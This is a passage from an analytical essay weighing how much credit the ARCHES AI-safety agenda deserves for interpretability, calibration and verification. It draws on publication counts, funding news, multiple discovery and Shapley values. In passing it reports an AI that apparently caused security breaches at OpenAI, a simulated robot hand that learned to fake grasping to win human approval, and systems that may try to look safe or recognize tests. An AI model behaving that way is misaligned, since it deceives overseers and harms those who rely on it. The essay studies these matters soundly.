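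Unlike Critch, Krueger did not think the incentives would lead companies to a good enough or early enough solution to the problem of one person delegating to one AI system. He also doubted that institutions could keep up with rapid technological change, and suggested imagining that everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah agreed with Krueger about the incentives, and said this was the source of his 10% estimate for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what their users want. That estimate assumed no special effort by people concerned with the long-term future.

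Critch's forecast and Krueger's objection are compatible. Companies will pay to fix faults that customers notice, so a topic can get a lot of money while the safety decision that ARCHES focused on gets much less. A company also has to make that decision before a release date that its competitors influence, whether or not the research is ready.

### How the forecast turned out

By one measure, interpretability stopped being neglected eight years earlier than Critch had forecast. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika rated how neglected twelve safety problems were, on a scale of one to three dots. Transparency got one dot, the least neglected rating, and so did "interpretable uncertainty", their name for calibration and clearer ways of expressing doubt. They did not rate formal verification.

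In an essay explaining the ratings, Hendrycks wrote that transparency had a large community and plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from DARPA. Companies also had an economic motive to work on it, because worries about human oversight limited sales of opaque systems for uses such as medicine. Anomaly detection, which aims to notice unfamiliar inputs, had a neglect rating of two dots, and calibration had perhaps three times as many researchers.

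In the same table, "honest AI", which includes examining a model's internal representations to find out whether it believes what it says, got three dots, the highest neglect rating. Hendrycks also called calibration against an adversary highly neglected, and a developer would need that kind of calibration if a system might be trying to look safe. He and Mazeika thus thought that very few people were working on the parts closest to ARCHES's purpose, even though the broad topics were crowded.

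The topics have grown since then. At the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 26 in 2020 to 744 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.7% to 6.1%, and reached 8.3% in 2026 at the two conferences whose papers are out. Interpretability was the largest category, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the boundaries are rough. It put ordinary explainable AI in a separate class.

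Mechanistic interpretability grew especially fast. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found three publications for 2022, nine for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and suggests that the number could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. It attributes the growth to the use of large models in medicine, law and national security, where explaining an output becomes a safety and regulatory requirement. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they don't show why people wrote the papers, and nearly every topic connected with language models grew in those years.

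Information about who wrote the papers is more helpful. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had one, or 16%. The count misses some links, and researchers without one may still worry about extinction. But most of the recent growth has come from people outside organizations devoted to AI safety.

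Those organizations have grown more slowly. About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year, and lists interpretability among the three largest categories.

Critch's forecast was right about the amount of work. It is harder to judge whether interpretability is still neglected in his sense, because he scored neglect relative to value, and checking a system becomes more valuable as the system becomes more capable. The field could grow twentyfold and still become more neglected by that measure.

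### Who pays for interpretability

Investors now treat interpretability as a business. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Goodfire says it has used interpretability to halve a language model's false statements. It also says it found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers by studying what a model trained on biological data had learned.

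Critch predicted these kinds of uses and didn't much look forward to them. Yet Goodfire also describes alignment as its mission, and OpenAI turned to it over a safety problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

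The episode supports both Critch's view and Krueger's. A large company wanted interpretability badly enough to consider paying billions for it, as Critch would have expected. But it was looking for an explanation after the breaches, and Krueger worried that commercial incentives would work too late.

Governance demand has also had an effect, though mostly without legal force. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess the company's models and safeguards from within. OpenAI presents this as meeting commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, and traces the plan to a pledge by Anthropic that Altman then matched. A competitor's example therefore seems to have mattered at least as much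 as any rule. Mowshowitz also finds that OpenAI has so far given the assessors less access than Altman promised.

### Three histories with something missing

One way to separate these causes is to imagine removing them one at a time, assuming in each case that AI models become just as capable on the same schedule. This assumption is artificial, since fear of catastrophic AI helped motivate the founding of Anthropic, and without Anthropic the models would have been different. The entries in the table are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

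| | Without ARCHES | Without any research motivated by existential safety | Without commercial or regulatory demand for the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Almost the same | Still a large field, with much less work on circuits and hidden aims; inspection before release unlikely by 2026 | A much smaller field, made up mostly of safety researchers and curious academics |
| Calibrated confidence | Almost the same | Slightly smaller; little interest in whether a model can predict its own alignment | Mostly statistics and forecasting, with less effort to reduce false answers |
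| Formal verification | Almost the same | Similar tools for checking networks; little or no work on guaranteed safe AI | Far fewer tools, and little for guaranteed safe AI to build on |

Without ARCHES, little would have changed in these three directions. Most of the later work came from people who had already started or had other reasons to start, and few of the later agendas cite ARCHES for these topics. Any difference would most likely have been in the work of Krueger and the people around him, though he too was interested in these subjects before ARCHES.

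Of the three directions, transparency would have lost the most without any research motivated by existential safety. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) confirms that safety motivates many studies in mechanistic interpretability. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers on safety, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. Without this funding and the researchers motivated by safety, others would still have probed language models for grammar and explained medical predictions, but they would have had less reason to look for a model's hidden aims, since hardly any customers were asking about them.

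The survey also gives reasons to think that someone would eventually have studied circuits anyway. It traces the methods to research from before 2020 and argues that people can learn from a model as well as audit it. A co-founder of Goodfire, for example, helped extract new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and teach them to a grandmaster. Researchers who wanted to learn from models would probably have built some of the same tools, perhaps several years later.

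The researchers who brought the safety motive to mechanistic interpretability got it from sources other than ARCHES, and the Circuits work was already under way when ARCHES appeared. The motive's influence is therefore not evidence of the paper's influence, and anyone who credits ARCHES with everything safety researchers did after 2020 has confused the two.

Commercial and regulatory demand matters most for verification. Aircraft makers, chip designers and their regulators had wanted proofs for decades, and the collision-avoidance networks that helped start neural-network verification came from aviation. Safety researchers could have written about guaranteed safe AI without that demand, but they would have had to build many of the tools themselves. Demand matters less for calibration, though more than for transparency. Forecasters and doctors need well-calibrated probabilities whatever technology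 companies do, but the recent effort to stop chatbots from presenting guesses as facts depends heavily on customers who dislike false answers.

Developers have not adopted the intended uses of calibration and verification, even with all three causes present, so these uses could not have been any rarer without ARCHES.

### Multiple discovery

Research on scientific discovery also gives a general reason to expect that removing one contributor would change little. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Merton argued that two or more scientists usually make the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. Merton added that many discoveries seem to have a single author only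 because other people stopped working on the problem once they saw the result in print.

The list can't show how common such cases are, because Merton and Barber were looking for them. The list also depends on what counts as the same discovery. For example, two groups may both have called for inspecting AI systems but meant quite different things by it.

Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model in 1963. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. About 368 apples stay on the tree, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. For any one person in the crowd, the chance that somebody else reaches for the same apple is

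1 − (999/1000)^999 ≈ 0.63

If that person had stayed at home, somebody else would have picked the apple 63% of the time. The figure is too low for popular topics, because scientists aren't blindfolded and tend to reach for fruit that looks ripe. The model also has only one round, whereas in real life somebody may pick a leftover apple the following year.

ARCHES's grouping of explanation, stated uncertainty and proof is probably a case of multiple discovery, since Seshia and colleagues had already linked the three. Its warning about rewarding a system for convincing people also has a close forerunner in a 2017 experiment, in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on human approval. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

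ARCHES demands a calibrated probability of alignment before release and advises hiding some formal safety criteria from developers. Others were less likely to propose these ideas soon, although the second extends an existing practice in machine learning. Both are also among the ideas in the first three directions that developers have done least to adopt, so if ARCHES was necessary for them, most of the benefit is still to come.

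### How much sooner the results came

If others would have done the same work eventually, the difference ARCHES made is a matter of time. A small calculation shows roughly how much time, given these assumptions:

- The field's output doubles every 24 months. This is a round number chosen for the example.
- ARCHES raised that output by 1%, and the increase lasts. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the effect.
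- A result arrives when output reaches a certain level, whoever produces it.
- The extra work is of the same kind and quality as the rest.

Without ARCHES, output after t months is proportional to 2^(t/24). With ARCHES it is 1.01 × 2^(t/24), so it reaches any given level s months earlier, where

2^(s/24) = 1.01

s = 24 × log2(1.01) ≈ 0.34 months

That is about ten days, regardless of the field's starting size or the date of the result. Bringing everything forward by a full year would take a lasting increase of 41%.

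The doubling time makes a large difference. Doubling takes about 44 months at the 21% annual growth rate of technical safety staff, but only about six months at the 2025 growth rate of papers on mechanistic interpretability.

| Doubling time | Results come sooner by, if ARCHES added 1% | Results come sooner by, if ARCHES added 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months (mechanistic interpretability papers) | 3 days | 27 days |
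| 24 months (the example) | 10 days | 3.3 months |
| 44 months (technical safety staff) | 19 days | 6 months |

In a fast-growing field, everyone else soon produces what one contributor adds. A lasting increase of 1% would also have to grow with the field. For technical safety as a whole, it would have meant three extra people in 2022 and six in 2025, all of whom would otherwise have done something else. ARCHES could plausibly have persuaded a few people to change careers, but it is harder to show that it had persuaded twice as many three years later.

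A one-time contribution has much less effect. Suppose a field had 100 results by 2020 and would have reached 800 by 2026, doubling three times. If ARCHES led to one extra result and gave no further help, the field would have 801, which puts it a little over one day ahead. If ARCHES made the field grow faster, the lead would keep widening. Shortening the doubling time by 1%, from 24 months to 23.76, would save about 22 days over the same three doublings. A report might do this by starting a group that trained new researchers, who then trained others. The spread of the term "existential safety" may have helped in this way, but it would have helped the whole subject, not these three directions in particular.

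Ten days could still matter if an important decision fell within them. Critch's argument about governance demand depends on this kind of timing, since a technique that arrives a week after lawmakers finish drafting a rule may have to wait years to be included. Earlier results could also do harm if they help competitors release powerful systems sooner.

The third assumption is the weakest. Some results can't come early however many people are working, because the thing they study doesn't exist yet. Nobody could have measured how often Claude Mythos Preview recognizes a test before Anthropic had trained the model. The calculation also doesn't apply to an idea that hardly anyone is working on, because there is no growing output of research to bring forward. For the alignment forecast that ARCHES proposed making before each release, the delay without ARCHES would be the time it took someone else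 to propose it and persuade a developer to try it.

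## How to divide credit for a research agenda

The evidence so far suggests that ARCHES had little effect on when people did the work in its first three directions. But besides making a difference, people also get credit for saying something first, predicting it, seeing a use that others missed, or teaching those who later did the work. Critch and Krueger's claim to credit is strong on some of these grounds and weak on others.

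### Five rules

Scientists usually credit whoever published a discovery first. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that this rule is good for society even though it gives no credit to a scientist who comes a close second. Once somebody has made a discovery, making it again adds little. If only the winner gets credit, scientists have a reason to spread out over several projects instead of all joining the most promising one.

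This reasoning applies less well to research agendas, because a recommendation does no good until someone acts on it. If nobody noticed the first call for inspecting AI systems, a person who repeated it persuasively may have done more good than the person who made it first.

The priority rule requires a dated public statement. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* describes disclosure to the scientific community as the first step in establishing priority. The rule disadvantages people who kept their ideas private, including the interpretability researchers who thought publishing might speed up dangerous AI.

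In practice, credit often goes to someone better known. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, give the example of Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of how neighborhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had begun work on a more general model twenty years earlier, and published it one issue before Schelling's in the same journal. But Schelling later wrote a book for a much wider audience. Rubin and Schneider also show with a simple model that well-connected scientists can accumulate credit at the expense of others even if nobody is biased and everyone is equally able. ARCHES may have lost some credit in a similar way when Sharkey and colleagues traced an aim much like one of its own to Olah.

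Counterfactual credit goes to people whose absence would have changed the outcome. Assigning it requires estimating what would have happened without them. It fails when someone else would have done the same work. As Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values*, Newton and Leibniz each get zero counterfactual credit for calculus, because either would have invented it without the other.

Credit for prediction requires a dated forecast, a checkable outcome, and some idea of how hard the forecast was to get right. In the November 2020 essay, Critch expected all ten research areas to become less neglected by 2030. Anyone who knew that AI was growing might have said the same, so he deserves little credit for the direction of the change. It was harder to predict that interpretability would change more than most of the others. This rule favors people who forecast trends over people who give warnings,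 because a warning can look like a mistake if developers heed it and the danger never appears.

Someone may also deserve credit for seeing a new use for an existing technique. Checking this requires searching earlier work for the same use and finding out whether the use is any good. The rule favors people who write agendas over people who build things, because describing a use takes much less work than making it possible. It is also easy to exploit, since almost any proposal is original if described narrowly enough. That objection doesn't rule out credit for ARCHES's demand for a calibrated probability of alignment, because such a figure could change whether a developer releases a system.

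Teaching is closest to what Critch and Krueger said they were trying to do. They wrote in their preface that their main goal was to show how researchers already concerned about existential safety "might begin thinking about the topic" from several technical perspectives. Critch also scored research areas separately for helpfulness and educational value, and gave interpretability 6 out of 10 for educational value.

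Good evidence of teaching would include interviews, reading lists and supervision records, ideally with a comparison group of similar researchers who never read the report. The rule favors professors with many students, but students tend to choose teachers who share their interests, so a teacher can get credit for work the student would have done anyway. It is also unclear how far back the credit should go. Critch thanks 18 people for conversations about AI and extinction that each lasted at least three hours, including Stuart Russell and Jessica Taylor, who had each led the writing of an earlier agenda.

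### Averaging over every order of joining

Counterfactual credits also don't have to add up to what people achieved together. Suppose mainstream researchers would have produced results worth 90 points without the agenda, the agenda would have produced nothing without researchers, and together they produced 100 points. The researchers get 100 points of counterfactual credit because none of the results would exist without them. The agenda gets 10 because it raised the total from 90 to 100, so the credits add up to 110 points for 100 points of results.

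Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoid this. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time in a random order, and that each is credited with the amount by which the total rises when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it as

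φ_i = E[v(P_i ∪ {i}) − v(P_i)]

Here P_i is the set of contributors who joined before contributor i, v gives the value that any set of contributors can produce on its own, and E is the average over all orders. The example has only two orders:

| Order of joining | Researchers add | Agenda adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, then agenda | 90 | 10 |
| Agenda, then researchers | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 95 | 5 |

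The shares now add up to 100. Only this method of division always makes the shares add up to the total, gives equal shares to interchangeable contributors, gives nothing to those who never add anything, and gives each person the same credit whether we divide two separate projects together or divide them one at a time and add up the results.

If a second agenda could replace the first, either one would raise the total from 90 to 100, and having both would add nothing more. The first agenda's counterfactual credit would fall from 10 to 0, and the second's would also be 0, even though the 10 points depended on having one of them. Three contributors can join in six orders, and the first agenda adds 10 points in only one of them, when it joins after the researchers and before the second agenda. Its Shapley value is therefore 10/6, or about 1.7. The second agenda gets the same, and the researchers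 get about 96.7.

Shapley calculated the same shares for a market in gloves. A pair sells for $1 and single gloves are worthless. If one trader has a left glove and another has a right glove, each gets 50 cents. If two traders have right gloves, each of those two gets about 17 cents, and if six do, each gets about 2 cents. Similarly, if k interchangeable agendas compete for the 10 points, each gets

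10 / (k(k + 1))

This matters for ARCHES because several earlier agendas covered the same topics. Russell et al. and Seshia et al. both called for verifying AI systems before Critch and Krueger did. If any one of these three agendas would have been enough, each gets about 0.8 points. Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five earlier agendas. If all six had been interchangeable, which they were not, each would get about 0.24 points.

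Agendas usually overlap only in part. Suppose that 8 of the 10 points came from naming a topic, which either of two agendas could have done, and 2 came from a use that only the first agenda described. The first agenda's share is

8/6 + 2/2 ≈ 2.3

and the second agenda's is about 1.3. More than 40% of the first agenda's credit comes from the 2 points that the other could not have supplied. For ARCHES, the best candidate for such points is the alignment forecast before release, but no leading developer has publicly adopted it, so those points are still hypothetical.

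### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values depend on who counts as a contributor. If Critch and Krueger count separately, and ARCHES needed both of them, the agenda's 10 points are split equally among three contributors instead of two. ARCHES's total share then rises from 5 to 6.7, although nothing about the history has changed. If ARCHES counts as one contributor and the researchers as ten groups, all of them necessary, its share falls to 0.9. In Sempere's invented example, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. The contributors to a research field could be counted as companies, laboratories or thousands of individuals, and no choice among these is obviously correct.

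Averaging over every order also ignores dates. Sempere considers this an advantage, because nobody can claim more credit by waiting until others have committed. But it is an odd way to write history, because half the orders in the first example put the agenda before mainstream research, which had existed for decades by 2020. If only the actual order counted, Russell and colleagues would get all 10 points for verification and ARCHES would get none, as under the priority rule.

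Calculating Shapley values takes far more information than anyone has. It requires a value for every combination of contributors, and 20 contributors form more than a million combinations. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) consider Shapley values the right method in principle for some charities, but think nobody ever has enough information to use them for foreign aid.

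Côté and Steuwer were concerned with benefits that arrive all at once. If a rock takes two farmers to move, the first to arrive achieves nothing alone, and the second seems to achieve everything. Averaging each farmer's contribution over both orders of arrival gives them equal credit. The alignment forecast could be a similar case, because it is useless until someone can make it reliably and a developer will act on it. Judging the proposal by its results so far could therefore overlook its contribution to a later success.

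Shapley also assumed that all contributors measure value on the same scale. A company that wants fewer faults in its products and a researcher who wants to prevent extinction may disagree about what a result is worth, or even whether it does more good than harm. Shapley's method can also divide blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model, though one release would have done all the damage. Each person has zero counterfactual blame, because the damage would have happened without them, but a tenth of the Shapley blame.

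Counterfactual credit has defenders too. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the mistake is to add the credits up. Each person's credit depends on what would have happened without that person alone, so the sum need not match what would have been lost without all of them. A commenter describes someone who could complete a project worth $1 billion at a cost of $2. If that person's share of the credit were one billionth, or $1, the action would look like a waste of money, although refusing to act would lose the whole benefit. Another commenter replies that the calculation should also subtract what everyone else could otherwise have achieved with their money and effort.

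Counterfactual credit seems the better guide for someone deciding whether to write an agenda, as long as they also count any researchers the agenda would draw away from better projects. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for dividing credit among people who all helped. For ARCHES, they mainly show how quickly an agenda's share shrinks when others could have replaced it. The exact shares depend on invented numbers.

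### A scorecard for the three directions

The scorecard has five lines, each scored from 0 (none) to 4 (about as much as anyone could ask for). Topic progress is how much the technique has improved since 2020, regardless of who improved it. Intended use is how far developers have adopted the use that ARCHES proposed. Priority is how much of the direction was new in 2020. Traced influence is how strongly the evidence connects later work to ARCHES. Forecast accuracy is how accurate the predictions in ARCHES and Critch's essay have been.

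| Direction | Line | Score | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Topic progress | 3 | High | Researchers can trace parts of a commercial model's reasoning, but much of it remains unexplained |
| | Intended use | 2 | High | Anthropic inspects models before release, but its findings about their internals have not decided a release |
| | Priority | 2 | Medium | Others had asked for inspection, but not to rule out a misaligned prepotent system |
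| | Traced influence | 1 | Low | A 2025 review cites ARCHES only for interpretability's general value; early blog posts might show more |
| | Forecast accuracy | 3 | Medium | Companies now pay for interpretability, as Critch expected |
| Calibrated confidence | Topic progress | 2 | Medium | Some models do well on ordinary questions but are very overconfident about new research |
| | Intended use | 1 | Medium | Confidence can help a running system decide when to stop, but leading developers publish no probability of alignment |
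| | Priority | 3 | Medium | The earlier agendas did not ask for that probability |
| | Traced influence | 0 | Medium | None of the four later works examined cites ARCHES on calibration |
| | Forecast accuracy | 1 | Low | Outside demand grew, as ARCHES expected for many directions, but Critch made no forecast for this one |
| Formal verification | Topic progress | 2 | High | Tools are much faster on small networks but cannot handle leading language models |
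| | Intended use | 1 | Medium | Developers write safety cases with little or no formal proof |
| | Priority | 1 | High | Russell and colleagues had published much of the direction five years earlier |
| | Traced influence | 1 | Medium | The 2025 review cites ARCHES for the goal, but the main paper on guaranteed safe AI does not |
| | Forecast accuracy | 2 | Medium | Many people now expect written safety arguments, as ARCHES predicted, but seldom formal ones |

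The scores are judgments, and confidence in them is lower where evidence may be hidden, for example because companies keep their internal risk estimates private. Teaching is not scored separately, because that would require asking ARCHES's readers what they did differently after reading it.

### How the verdict changes with the rule

By the priority rule, ARCHES deserves the most credit for calibration and the least for verification, where most of the credit belongs to Russell and colleagues and to Seshia and colleagues. By the counterfactual rule, ARCHES deserves very little credit for any of the three directions. For transparency, much more of the counterfactual credit goes to the Circuits researchers and the funders of work like theirs.

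Judged by its predictions, ARCHES deserves the most credit for transparency, but the most specific forecast is in an essay that Critch wrote alone. Krueger also deserves some credit for doubting that commercial incentives would work early enough.

ARCHES does best under the rule that rewards a new use, because it connected each technique to a decision about release, which hardly anyone else had done for calibration. But it earns this credit for a good idea that developers have mostly not carried out. On teaching, the most promising evidence is the work of Krueger's students and collaborators, though Krueger may deserve the credit for that rather than ARCHES.

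Transparency scores 11 out of 20 in total, and calibration and verification score 7 each. The tie is misleading because the two earned their points differently. ARCHES contributed its most original idea to calibration, but nobody seems to have taken it up. Its verification proposals were much less original, but at least one later review cites them. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how the criteria are weighted, and no fact about the research determines the right weights. Doubling the weight of priority would put calibration ahead by 10 to 8, while doubling the weight of traced influence would put verification ahead by 8 to 7.

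A total would also combine the achievements of different people. Thousands of researchers earned the points for topic progress, and ARCHES deserves a share only to the extent that it influenced them. A report that nobody read would still score well on topic progress if its topics happened to advance.

### Common errors

ARCHES doesn't deserve credit for a topic's growth just because it listed the topic. Critch and Krueger deliberately drew their 29 directions from very different areas of AI research, so some were almost bound to grow later, especially as AI research grew as a whole. A fair test would compare the growth of the listed topics with that of similar topics that ARCHES left out, and check whether the listed ones had already been growing faster before 2020.

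People also sometimes mistake a correct forecast for a cause. If Critch was right that commercial demand would make interpretability grow, most of that growth would have come without him, so the success of his forecast is, if anything, evidence that ARCHES was not needed for the growth.

Dismissing ARCHES because its topics were already popular would also be a mistake. Many people can work on a technique without considering every important use for it. Hardly any of the people working on calibration, for example, had considered using it to forecast alignment.
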